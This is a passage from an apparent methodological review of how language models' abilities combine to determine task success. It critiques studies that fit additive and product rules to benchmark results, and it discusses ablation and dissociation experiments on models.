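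| Ability (share of items that demand it) | τ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control (100%) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Language (100%) | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Factual knowledge (99%) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Action planning and simulation (94%) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Instrumental reasoning (92%) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
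| Memory for events (50%) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Social cognition (42%) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Object permanence (36%) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Average of the eight | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Lowest | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The weakest results at τ = 0 are for the three abilities that nearly every item demands. When margins are averaged, we can infer little more from the answers than the total of these three. If we could infer only the total, the best estimate would divide it equally, and each estimate would correlate with the true level at 1/√3, or about 0.58. The actual correlations, 0.61 to 0.73, are not much better. The profiles (2, 5) and (5, 2) posed the same problem, and adding items that don't demand one of the three abilities would help.

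Language is an extreme case. Every item demands it, but 97% of the ratings are at level 1 or 2. Such items can identify a system with very poor language ability, but they hardly distinguish a system at level 5 from one at level 6.

Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 because the lowest correlation for any ability was highest at that value (0.76, compared with 0.72 at τ = 2). That difference is small for 20 simulated systems. More importantly, they used the same τ to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the table can't show which value real tasks follow, and they leave that question open. A tougher simulation would generate answers under one rule and analyse them under another, to show how wrong the profiles could be if the analyst assumed the wrong rule.

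The simulations also showed that a system's overall level of ability is hard to estimate if each system has its own constant, which the model adds to the combined margin of every item. Raising all of a system's abilities by 1 and lowering its constant by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so an able system can't be distinguished from one with a favourable constant by their answers. When the researchers estimated a separate constant for each system, the estimated overall level correlated with the true one at 0.12. With one constant shared by all the systems, the correlation was 0.98. Estimates of each system's relative strengths and weaknesses correlated with the true values at 0.92 either way.

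Sharing the constant worked so well partly because the simulated systems all had the same one. A real model that often gives answers in the wrong format would lose marks on every kind of item, and the shared constant would make all its abilities look lower. The levels are also relative to the other systems in the analysis, so they can't be compared with levels from a separate analysis.

### The profiles of six models

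Prunty and colleagues then profiled three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini). The table's last column shows how strongly the uncertainty about each ability was tied to the uncertainty about another ability. A value near 1 would mean the analysis could hardly separate the two abilities.

| Ability | Average level | Pass rate on items that demand it | Strongest tie to another estimate |
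|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.59 | 59% | 0.27 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% | 0.23 |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% | 0.40 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 59% | 0.33 |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56% | 0.31 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57% | 0.61 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 57% | 0.66 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 46% | 0.73 |

All six models were strong in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning actions and in reasoning about objects and what can be done with them. The differences between abilities were much larger than the differences between models.

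The profiles are more uneven than the pass rates. Factual knowledge and instrumental reasoning have almost the same pass rate, because most items demand both, but their levels are more than 4 apart. The gap comes from how success changes as each demand rises, and from the rule that converts those changes into levels. The three weakest abilities were also the hardest to separate from others in the analysis.

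The choice of rule can greatly change the estimate of an ability. Suppose an item demands level 2 of five abilities, and a system with level 5 in four of them passes such items half the time. Leaving out the constant, the fifth ability would be 2.4 under the product rule, 2.0 under the strict minimum and 0.4 under the soft minimum at τ = 1. If the margins were averaged, it would have to be −10, so an analyst using that rule would probably conclude that the other four abilities were lower than 5. Changing the rule may well preserve the order of the abilities but may change the size of the gaps between them. Fitting the same results with several values of τ would show which differences are robust.

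The highest and lowest levels are doubtful for other reasons too. No merged demand reached level 5 on any item, so a level of 5.59 for knowledge is beyond anything the battery tested. About 95% of the simulated levels would have been between 1.4 and 4.6, so the simulations provide little evidence about profiles as uneven as these. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another, so part of the gap between knowledge and object permanence could come from how they wrote the rubrics.

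Newer models may have different profiles. Most of the six are small or inexpensive versions, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. The battery is also mostly text and includes little long-term planning or tool use, so it may understate how much models differ in those areas. Even among these six, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 for action planning and simulation, while the next best model reached 2.37 and the other four averaged about 1.3. Object permanence and instrumental reasoning were still among the weakest abilities of both Gemini 3 models.

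## Testing whether strengths offset weaknesses in real results

Prunty and colleagues chose a value of τ first and estimated the abilities afterwards. An evaluator with enough results can instead fit several combination rules to the same table of passes and failures and see which one predicts it best. This works only if the rules make different predictions for some of the systems in the table.

Suppose an item demands an average amount of each of two abilities. Item response models usually set the average at 0, so both demands are 0. System A has ability levels of 2 and −2, and System B has levels of 0 and 0. Under the additive rule, both systems have a total margin of 0 and a 0.50 chance of passing. Under the product rule, A's chance is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.10, and B's is 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25.

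Systems whose two abilities are always equal give no such contrast. The rules initially predict different results for them, but a fitting program can remove nearly all of the difference by adjusting the item's difficulty and weights. In this table, the adjusted additive rule gives each ability a weight of 0.65 and raises the item's difficulty by 1.15.

| Levels | Product rule | Adjusted additive rule |
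|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 3 and −3 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Only the uneven systems in the last two rows can show which rule fits better, and only if they are tested on a fair number of items. If System A passed 10 of 100 items like this one, that result would be about 650 times as probable under the product rule as under the adjusted additive rule. If it passed 2 of 20, the ratio would be less than 4.

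These ratios are calculated as if A's ability levels were known. In practice, the program estimates those levels from the same answers, so it can also fit A's failures to the additive rule by lowering its estimate of A's stronger ability. Items that require only one ability prevent this, because the answers to them determine each level separately.

The higher the correlation between two abilities, the fewer systems will be strong in one and weak in the other. If the abilities are unrelated, 1 system in 8 will be in the top quarter for one and the bottom quarter for the other. If they are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.75, about 1 in 150 will be.

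### Held-out error, AIC and BIC

For each rule, the fitting program looks for the system levels and item difficulties that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. A rule with more adjustable numbers can usually match those results more closely, but some of what it matches is chance variation. Analysts therefore need a measure that doesn't score a rule higher just for having more adjustable numbers.

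One option is to compare how well the rules predict held-out answers. The usual error measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is −ln of the probability the rule assigned to the actual outcome, averaged over those answers. Lower scores are better. A rule that predicted a pass with probability 0.9 scores 0.11 if the system passed and 2.30 if it failed, while always predicting 0.5 scores 0.69. Holding out single answers tests whether a rule can fill gaps for systems and items it already has data on. Holding out whole items or whole systems is a harder test and closer to what a deployer needs.

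The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, don't require hiding anything. Both start from the misfit, −2 ln L, where L is the probability of the whole table under the fitted rule. They then add a penalty for k, the number of adjustable parameters:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L \qquad\qquad \text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

As with AIC, lower BIC values are better. In BIC, n is the number of independent observations, and the penalty is larger than AIC's once n reaches 8. For a table of systems and items, there is no settled convention for whether n is the number of systems or the number of answers.

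All these measures average over the whole table, so a rule can score well and still be wrong about a few systems. For System A, the adjusted additive rule's expected error is about 0.06 per answer higher than the product rule's. If 1 system in 150 is like A and the rest are even, the additive rule's average error is only 0.0004 higher, although it predicts more than twice as many passes as A will get.

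### A direct test on planning problems

Huang and colleagues fitted both rules to results on ACPBench-Hard from small and medium-sized open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The benchmark has eight kinds of planning task with 130 problems each, and a symbolic program checks the answers. Some tasks concern single actions, such as listing the actions that are possible now or finding the first faulty step in a plan. Others concern all the situations that could arise, such as naming an action that can never become possible.

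The models answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or with scratch files for tracking a search. The researchers treated each model under each condition as a separate system. The current version of the study lists 11 models, but according to its appendix, the comparison of rules comes from an earlier set of nine models under three conditions, or 27 systems. To measure the held-out error, the researchers hid a random fifth of the answers at a time.

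| Abilities | Rule | Held-out error | Held-out accuracy | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| 2 | Additive | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| 2 | Product | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| 3 | Additive | 0.352 | 84.6% | 25,071 | 25,715 |
| 3 | Product | 0.321 | 86.2% | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| 4 | Additive | 0.352 | 84.6% | 27,171 | 28,030 |
| 4 | Product | 0.319 | 86.3% | 24,773 | 25,632 |

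The model that multiplied two abilities had the lowest AIC and BIC. Going from one ability to four reduced held-out error, and 85% of that reduction came from adding the second ability. Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning, which is judging single actions and their immediate effects, and structural enumeration, which is working out which states a problem can ever reach. They conclude that strength in one can't fully offset weakness in the other.

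That conclusion may be true, but the additive rule had little chance of winning. With two abilities, the version they fitted is

$$P = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - d)$$

Each system's ability levels affect the predictions only through their sum, with the same weights on every problem. Systems at (2, −2) and (0, 0) would have identical chances on all 1,040 problems, so a single number per system would predict the results just as well. All three additive rows are in effect one-ability models, which is why their error stays between 0.352 and 0.353. Their small advantage over the first row probably comes from the priors, the starting assumptions that pull every level towards an average. With several levels to adjust, the program can move the sum further before the pull becomes strong.

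A fair rival would let each item, or at least each of the eight tasks, weight the two abilities differently:

$$P = \sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)$$

A model could then be good at judging actions and bad at enumerating states, and its results on the eight tasks would reflect both. The product rule can describe such a model because it gives every item a separate difficulty for each ability, but the additive rule that Huang and colleagues fitted can't. So the improvement from 0.353 to 0.325 combines the effects of including a second ability that affects the predictions and of multiplying instead of adding.

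### Checking the penalties

The AIC and BIC figures are also too high for the two-ability additive rule. The table counts 2,178 parameters for it, the same as for the product rule, but half of them are redundant because the levels and difficulties matter only as sums. If we count 1,089, as in the one-ability model, its AIC falls from 23,033 to about 20,855, which is below the product rule's 20,978 instead of above it.

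The printed BIC values have a different problem, which is that they seem to use the number of models, 9, as the sample size n, although the fit used 27 systems and 28,080 answers. BIC adds a penalty of ln(n) for each parameter. Subtracting the misfit from the printed values and dividing by the number of parameters gives 2.197, which is ln(9). The table shows BIC for other values of n.

| n | One ability | Two abilities, product rule |
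|---|---|---|
| 9 (as printed) | 21,460 | 21,408 |
| 10 | 21,574 | 21,637 |
| 27 (systems) | 22,656 | 23,801 |
| 28,080 (answers) | 30,221 | 38,931 |

Any n of 10 or more favours a single ability, but I wouldn't conclude from this that planning is one. The priors hold most item difficulties close to their task's average, so the parameters are much less free than their number suggests. Both criteria therefore probably penalise the product rule too heavily, which makes them poor guides here in either direction.

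### What the held-out error supports

The held-out error is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on counting parameters. A drop from 0.357 to 0.325 means the typical probability given to the correct outcome rose from 0.70 to 0.72. If the answers are independent, an improvement of this size over thousands of held-out answers is unlikely to be luck.

The 27 systems are not fully independent, because they are nine models from three families, each tested under three conditions. Huang and colleagues hid answers at random, so when they hid a model's answer to a problem, its answers to the same problem under the other two conditions usually stayed in the data. They acknowledge that they don't report how much the error varied between the five rounds. They also compared the product rule's fit on the real table with its fit on 1,000 tables with shuffled task labels and 1,000 with shuffled answers,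 and it fitted the real table better every time. The additive rule might well have passed the same test, since shuffling tests whether the pattern could be due to chance, not whether the rule has the right form.

The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. In a later fit to the larger set of models, only one of the eight tasks, listing every action that is possible now, was harder than average on both abilities. Finding the first faulty step in a plan was hard on judging actions (+1.51) but easy on enumerating states (−1.64). Naming an action that can never become possible showed the opposite pattern, and models passed it only about 3% of the time. If most tasks draw mainly on one ability, most of the table provides no evidence about how two abilities combine.

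The uneven models were also all stronger at judging actions than at enumerating states. In the later fit, going from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters raised the estimated ability to judge actions by about 15 units, but raised the ability to enumerate states by only about a quarter of a unit. Step-by-step reasoning raised the estimate for judging actions by 1.8 units and lowered the one for enumerating states by 0.4. The results for the large models therefore show what happens when judgement of actions is strong and enumeration is not. Testing whether strong enumeration would make up for poor judgement of actions would require models with the opposite profile.

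When one ability hardly varies between systems, the product rule is also hard to distinguish from a simpler model. Its factor for enumeration is then nearly the same for every system on a given item, so it acts as a ceiling on that item's pass rate. A one-ability model with a separate ceiling for each item would make similar predictions, and these ceilings can have other causes, such as errors in the answer key. Huang and colleagues later found an error like this in a problem about landmarks, the facts that must hold at some point in every valid plan. The answer key lists a true landmark as a non-landmark, so even a perfect planner could lose marks on that kind of problem.

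The study shows that a single number per system doesn't capture a real pattern in these planning results. It is weaker evidence that the two abilities multiply, because the researchers didn't try an additive rule with task-specific weights or a one-ability model with ceilings. Their experiments that supply the missing enumeration test more directly whether enumeration is a bottleneck.

### Evidence from larger tables

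Other recent studies of language models mostly choose in advance a rule for how abilities combine. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares statistical models that differ in the number of underlying skills, from 1 to 12, but not in how those skills combine.

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, analysed 2,765 language models on 903 hard mathematics problems. They used DINA, a rule from cognitive diagnosis that treats every required skill as necessary, because multi-step problems seem to work that way. Models that lacked a required skill still passed about 15% of the time, and models with all the required skills passed only about half the time. Without a competing rule fitted to the same data, it is hard to know whether one that lets strong skills partly make up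 for missing ones would have explained more.

The method also revises the list of skills each problem requires while it fits the all-skills rule. For one geometry problem, it added equation solving to a list that had contained only the range of functions. That addition makes sense because the solution involves an equation. But if the rule is wrong, such revisions can hide some of the misfit. Testing the rule therefore requires skill lists that are set before the fitting starts.

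Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, decided which skills each item requires before fitting their model. They had GPT-4o-mini name the skills required by 9,523 items from five benchmarks, grouped the answers into 100 skills, and estimated each skill for 3,811 models. Their neural network ensures that more of a skill never lowers the predicted chance of passing, but doesn't otherwise restrict how skills combine. They illustrate the result with two items whose answers they left out of the fitting. One is a puzzle about people trading books, which requires tracking both the order of events and who holds what. The other is a writing task labelled as requiring word-count limits and Urdu dialogue.

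| Skills mastered | Book-trading puzzle | Writing task |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Only event order / word count | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Only trades / Urdu dialogue | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Arda and colleagues describe the puzzle as requiring both skills, and a calculation supports them. Under the product rule, each skill multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor. Tracking events raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.33, a factor of 3.3, and tracking trades raises it by a factor of 2.2. For both skills together, the rule predicts 0.10 × 3.3 × 2.2, or about 0.73, and the actual figure was 0.74. The additive rule, which multiplies the odds instead, predicts only 0.56.

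This is an unusually close match, but it's only one item, which the researchers picked as an illustration. Models with both skills are also likely to be better in general, which could raise the top figure under any rule. Repeating the calculation on every item that lists two skills would be a much stronger test, and the data already exist.

The writing task is less clear. Arda and colleagues call it compensatory because either skill is enough, but models with only the Urdu skill failed more often than they passed. The product rule can't explain the figures, since it would require models with both skills to have a chance of passing above 1. For those models, the additive rule predicts 0.99 and the alternative-route rule 0.98. The actual figure was 0.93, slightly below the 0.97 for models with only the word-count skill. The simplest explanation is that the task mostly requires control of word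 count, and Urdu skill adds little once a model has that.

If an item's label includes a skill the item doesn't need, systems without that skill can still pass it, and their success will look as if another ability had made up for the missing one. Three annotators checked 780 of the skill-question pairings in *SkillEval* and rejected about one in six by majority vote. They didn't check whether the labels left out any required skills.

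Even a sample of 3,811 models can include very few with a particular combination of strength and weakness. Arda and colleagues count 167 models that have mastered divisibility rules and 55 that have mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls. All but three of the 55 have also mastered divisibility. A study of whether skill with dice problems makes up for weakness in divisibility would therefore depend on three models, while 115 models have mastered divisibility but not dice rolls.

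Their prediction results also bear on the planning study. When they hid single answers, a model with one ability but a separate difficulty and steepness for every item had an AUC of 0.86. The version with 100 skills reached 0.82, because it had to predict an item's difficulty from its text. Item-specific parameters therefore help a great deal in predicting missing answers, however many abilities a model has. In the planning study, the product rule had two useful difficulties per item and the additive rule had only one, which may explain some of the product rule's lower error.

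### What the wrong rule does to the estimates

An analyst can use the wrong rule without noticing. Tamano and colleagues report that Spray and colleagues (1990) and DeMars (2016) fitted both rules to data that followed the product rule and got very similar results on average. In DeMars's simulations, the results were most similar when the skills were highly correlated, as they tend to be across AI systems.

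In 2018, Buchholz and Hartig studied simulated test-takers with one strong skill and one weak one, for whom the rules disagree most. The additive rule substantially underestimated their stronger skill. Tamano and colleagues then worked out why and checked their explanation by simulating a million learners. The learners followed the product rule, and their skills were uncorrelated. Their test had 100 problems that required two skills and 10 problems for each skill alone. The table shows the average error of the additive rule's estimates, in standard deviations of the skill.

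| Learners | Error in skill 1 | Error in skill 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter in both | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Top quarter in skill 1, bottom quarter in skill 2 | −0.39 | +0.01 |
| Bottom quarter in skill 1, top quarter in skill 2 | +0.02 | −0.44 |
| Just below average in both | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| Bottom quarter in both | +0.17 | +0.16 |

The average level in the top quarter is 1.27, so the stronger skill of the learners in the second row would appear to be about 0.88. The estimate of their weak skill is almost exactly right. The overestimates in the last two rows are smaller and come partly from the prior, which pulls low estimates up towards the average.

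The additive fit underestimates the stronger skill even though the weaker one causes the failures. Suppose some clauses have slightly smudged print and difficult legal language. Most systems can read them, so passing depends on knowledge of contract language, and the fit gives that knowledge a large weight and reading a small one. The contract reader fails many of these clauses because it reads worse than most systems. Since reading has so little weight, lowering the system's estimated reading level would hardly change the predictions. The fitting program instead lowers its estimated knowledge of contracts, which changes them a lot. Other items in the test, including those that demand only one skill, limit the error but don't remove it.

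The error makes an uneven system look more even than it is. Searching for uneven systems with an additive model will therefore find too few of them, and those are the systems that could have shown the additive rule to be wrong. The reported uncertainties don't reveal the error either. Tamano and colleagues calculated the variance of the items' difficulties and weights with the usual formula and with one that allows for a wrong rule, and the results differed by less than 1.5% on average.

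The same problem affects anyone who tracks abilities over time. In simulations of learners whose skills change as they practise, Tamano and Mochihashi found that an additive model significantly underestimated the skills, while a product model recovered them accurately. A developer who used an additive model to track successive versions of an AI system could similarly underestimate their abilities.

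Less is known about the opposite error, fitting the product rule to results that follow the additive one. Tamano and colleagues expect this to overestimate the weaker skill of uneven test-takers and slightly underestimate both skills of those near the average, but they haven't tested it. If they are right, this error would also make uneven systems look more even, by raising the estimate of the weaker skill instead of lowering that of the stronger one.

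### A checklist for comparing rules

1. **Choose the rivals before fitting.** Include a one-ability model, a one-ability model with a ceiling for each item, an additive rule with weights that vary by item or task, and the product rule. If systems could do the task in another way, add the alternative-route rule.
2. **Count the uneven systems in both directions.** Use items that demand only one ability to find them, because estimates from a combined model already depend on its rule. If only a handful of systems are uneven in one direction, draw no conclusion about that direction.
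3. **Have people check the demand ratings.** They should look for demands that the item doesn't really have and for ones that are missing, starting with the items on which the rules disagree most.
4. **Simulate the comparison.** Generate results under each rule for the same number of systems and items, fit all the rivals, and record how often the procedure picks the right one. If it does little better than chance, collect more uneven systems or more items before interpreting the real results.
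5. **Fit every rule equally thoroughly.** Huang and colleagues started the product fit from eight random points and the additive fit from one. This did no harm, because their additive rule has only one best fit, but a version with item-specific weights can have several. Count only parameters that can change a prediction.
6. **Hide more than single answers.** Repeat the comparison with whole items hidden, using their rated demands to predict the results, and then with whole model families hidden. Report how much the difference between rules varies from one repeat to the next.
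7. **State the n used in BIC.** Calculate it with both the number of systems and the number of answers. If the order of the rules changes, don't use BIC to choose between them.
8. **Look at the uneven systems separately.** Compare their predicted and actual pass rates on items that demand both abilities. If the product rule is the right one, an additive rule will tend to predict too many passes there, even when its average error looks fine.
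9. **Publish the profiles under every rule that survives.** If two rules predict equally well but give a system different levels, a reader who needs those levels should see both.

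## Adding or removing one ability to see what changes

The best evidence about how two abilities combine to determine success comes from systems that are strong in one and weak in the other, but tables of existing results often contain few such systems. An experimenter can create one by raising or lowering a single ability while keeping the tasks the same. The experimenter can then retest the other ability on items that require only that ability, to check whether it also changed, and retest the system on tasks that require both, to see whether its success rate changed.

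The table applies this to the contract reader on clause 22, where its margins are −2 in reading and +3 in contract language.

| Change | Additive rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Reading raised by 2 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Contract language raised by 2 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Contract language lowered by 2 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Improving reading helps under both the additive rule and the product rule, so it can show that poor reading is holding the system back, but not whether more knowledge of contracts would have made up for it. Changing the stronger ability, knowledge of contracts, tests compensation more directly because it has a large effect under the additive rule and almost none under the product rule.

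Real interventions are less precise, since researchers can't raise one ability by exactly two levels. Instead, they disable parts of a model, give it the result of a step it does badly, or take away an input or tool.

### What a double dissociation shows

Neuropsychologists have long learned about abilities from what people lose after brain injuries. In a double dissociation, one injury impairs one function but not a second, and a different injury does the reverse. In the standard example in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

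To see why both directions matter, suppose that disabling part A of a model lowers its maths score from 80% to 40% and leaves its reading score at 80%. Both scores could still depend on one shared resource, if the reading test needs less of it. Now suppose that disabling part B instead leaves maths at 80% and lowers reading to 40%. The maths scores would then imply that the model has less of the shared resource without A than without B, while the reading scores would imply that it has more. This contradiction rules out a single resource that raises both scores. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the general form of this argument.

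The main objection is to inferring separate modules from evidence of more than one resource. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to read words aloud. Some damage mostly impaired its reading of abstract words and other damage mostly impaired its reading of concrete ones, although the network had no module for either. Random damage to the same pathway could produce either pattern. Anyone who disables enough random parts of a language model and reports only the most striking pair of results could therefore find a double dissociation that is little evidence of how the model is organised.

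Kadlec and van Rooij recommend looking for a stronger pattern than a double dissociation, the "reversed association" described by Dunn and Kirsner in 1988, in which two scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. This pattern is enough to infer at least two processes. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* argues that the extra condition this requires helps only when researchers don't know whether a higher number means more of what they are measuring. Higher accuracy on a test is known to mean more of the ability, so an ordinary double dissociation should be enough for AI systems.

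*Systemic neuropsychology* adds that a double dissociation can result from how a patient's brain reorganises after an injury. This is largely not a problem for language models, because their weights stay fixed unless somebody trains them again.

Even a convincing double dissociation leaves the combination rule open, because a task may still require both abilities.

### Disabling parts of language models

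Developers don't build language models with separate parts for grammar, knowledge and reasoning, but training might still produce them. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats this as an open question.

The clearest separation so far is between reasoning and stored knowledge. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They estimated how sharply the model's average error over many texts would rise if its weights changed in each of many directions. The rise is larger for directions the model uses on many texts than for those it uses on only a few. They then removed the directions with small effects from three late layers and compared the edited model's scores with the original's.

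| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 is 220 instead of 260. The results for factual questions show that an outside source can make up for a missing ability. The model lost up to a quarter of its score when it had to recall facts but very little when it could look for them in a supplied text, so finding a fact in a text evidently doesn't require being able to recall it.

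This is a dissociation in one direction only, because no edit removed reasoning while leaving factual recall intact. Reducing a single resource, such as how precisely the weights store information, could produce the same order of losses if recitation needs the most of it and logic the least. The researchers also tuned the edit to suppress memorised text, so the size of that loss partly reflects their choices. The losses in arithmetic and factual recall are more informative because the edit was not tuned to cause them. Factual recall also declined unevenly. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives, one of the rarest kinds of fact in the test, fell by 78%, while accuracy on some of the most common kinds hardly changed.

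Other attempts start from an ability and look for the parts that produce it. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, borrowed a method from brain imaging. They looked for units involved in theory of mind, the understanding of what other people believe, by comparing activity on ten stories about false beliefs with activity on ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared activity on hard and easy sums. They then switched off the 1% of units that responded most and, for comparison, did the same with the least responsive units and with random ones.

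Jamaa and colleagues switched off units selected for theory of mind or mathematics in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. This reduced performance no more than the control conditions did. On a mathematics benchmark, switching off the least responsive units reduced performance most. Switching off the units selected for mathematics also impaired theory of mind more than switching off the units selected for theory of mind. Without the controls, some of these drops would have looked like evidence for specialised parts. The researchers suspect that the stories and arithmetic problems they used to select units were too narrow to identify the right ones.

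*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used similar controls in 20 models and found that disabling units associated with theory of mind also affected pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The researchers conclude that the two abilities are not independent because they rely on some of the same units. Given the negative results of Jamaa and colleagues, this conclusion depends heavily on how well the method finds the relevant units.

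Several studies compare damaged models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damage to attention layers, which move information between words, caused different symptoms from damage to feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. But the models' combinations of symptoms differed from those of patients more than they resembled them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates two contrasting failures at retelling Cinderella. Llama-2-7B-chat produced fragments after the researchers disabled some of its attention heads. Qwen3.5-9B wrote fluently but irrelevantly after they added a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Since these examples involve different models and different interventions, they aren't a double dissociation.

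Researchers can also study models that lack an ability by design. For example, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes comparing text-only models with models trained on speech to test whether reading by spelling and reading by sound are separable. This comparison doesn't require damaging a model, but the two models will usually differ in other ways too.

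Observing a model's internal activity gives weaker evidence that two abilities are independent than adding or removing one of them does. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language and arithmetic occupy separate regions of a model's internal representations. Two abilities could be separate in this way and still fail together when a part they share breaks.

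### Supplying the missing enumeration

The planning study by Huang and colleagues adds an ability instead of removing one. Their statistical comparison suggested that models judge single actions fairly well but are poor at listing the states a problem can reach. If this weakness is what limits them, a model that is given the complete list should do better.

The researchers used planning software to work out which facts and actions were reachable, and checked the results by proof or by replaying a plan. They put this information into the prompt without stating the answer. In another condition, the model had to write a Python program to enumerate the reachable facts and actions. In a third, it analysed its failures and tried again. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B on 130 problems of each kind.

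| Task | Step-by-step reasoning | Full enumeration supplied | Own program | Retries after analysing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts can become true | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% | 63.1% |
| Facts that every plan must pass through | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% | 65.4% |
| An action that can never become possible | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Actions possible now | 39.2% | 43.8% | 27.7% | 46.9% |
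| Effects of an action | 76.2% | 74.6% | 13.1% | 82.3% |
| First faulty step in a plan | 93.1% | 94.6% | 55.4% | 96.2% |

On the first task, the full enumeration produced 17 more correct answers out of 130. Its content was probably responsible, since padding of the same length with no useful information made no difference, and a false enumeration that supported the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 22.8 points. A partial list also lowered accuracy, from 55.4% without evidence to 36.9%, perhaps because the model treated missing facts as unreachable. This drop contradicted the preregistered prediction that accuracy would rise steadily with the amount of evidence.

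The other two enumeration tasks fit this explanation less well. Giving the model a list of every possible action should make it much easier to name an impossible one, but the number of correct answers on that task rose only from 9 to 13. Something besides enumeration must be limiting the model there, such as the difficulty of comparing a long list with all the actions one could describe.

Huang and colleagues also re-estimated the model's two abilities from its new answers. Supplying the enumeration raised the estimate for enumeration (95% interval +0.22 to +0.80) and left the estimate for judging actions about the same. This matches their prediction, but the estimates summarise the same passes and failures as the table, so they are not a separate measurement. The researchers conclude that only changing who does the enumerating affects enumeration ability. That is too strong, because retrying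 after analysing failures raised the same estimate by a similar amount (+0.45 to +0.71) and also raised the estimate for judging actions.

Having the model write a program tests whether coding can stand in for enumeration, because the computer does the enumerating and the model only has to describe the problem correctly in code. On the first task, the model scored 35.4% this way, well below its score with ordinary reasoning. Of the 130 attempts, 18 produced no program, ran too long or used too much memory. Another 68 produced a wrong result, mostly because the model encoded the problem incorrectly, according to the researchers. The programs also did badly on tasks that need little enumeration, such as predicting an action's effects, so the model had difficulty writing the programs in general.

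The program enumerated correctly on 325 of the 1,040 problems, and the model's final answer was right on all 325. The automatic error check seems to have judged the enumeration by the verdict the program printed, so this result may show little more than that the model can copy a correct verdict. It does show that enumerating with a program works once the problem is encoded correctly. Using a program replaced a weakness in enumeration with a weakness in translating problems into code, and a model that programs better might have neither weakness.

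Changing the question's format had a larger effect. Accuracy averaged about 3% across models and conditions when the model had to come up with an impossible action itself, but was about 66% when it could choose from a list of candidates. The list removes most of the need to enumerate actions, but it also allows guessing and makes the answer easier to check, so the rise can't be attributed to enumeration alone. Accuracy at listing the currently possible actions, a task mainly about judging actions, rose by a similar amount.

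Huang and colleagues repeated the main experiment on Gemma-4-12B. Supplying the enumeration raised its accuracy on the first task from 46.9% to 66.2%, while using programs it wrote itself gave 16.9%. For about a third of all the problems, it never produced a program that ran. Both models in the study are open-weight and of modest size, and the researchers did not test the leading commercial ones. The experiment shows that missing enumeration limits these two models on one kind of planning problem, but not that it limits language models in general or that code can't make up for it.

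It also doesn't settle how the two abilities combine, because supplying the weaker ability would help under either rule, as with the contract reader's reading. The direct test would be to improve a model's judgement of single actions and see whether its results on enumeration problems stay the same. So far, the evidence on that comes from comparing small models with large ones, which also differ in many other ways.

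### Aids outside the model

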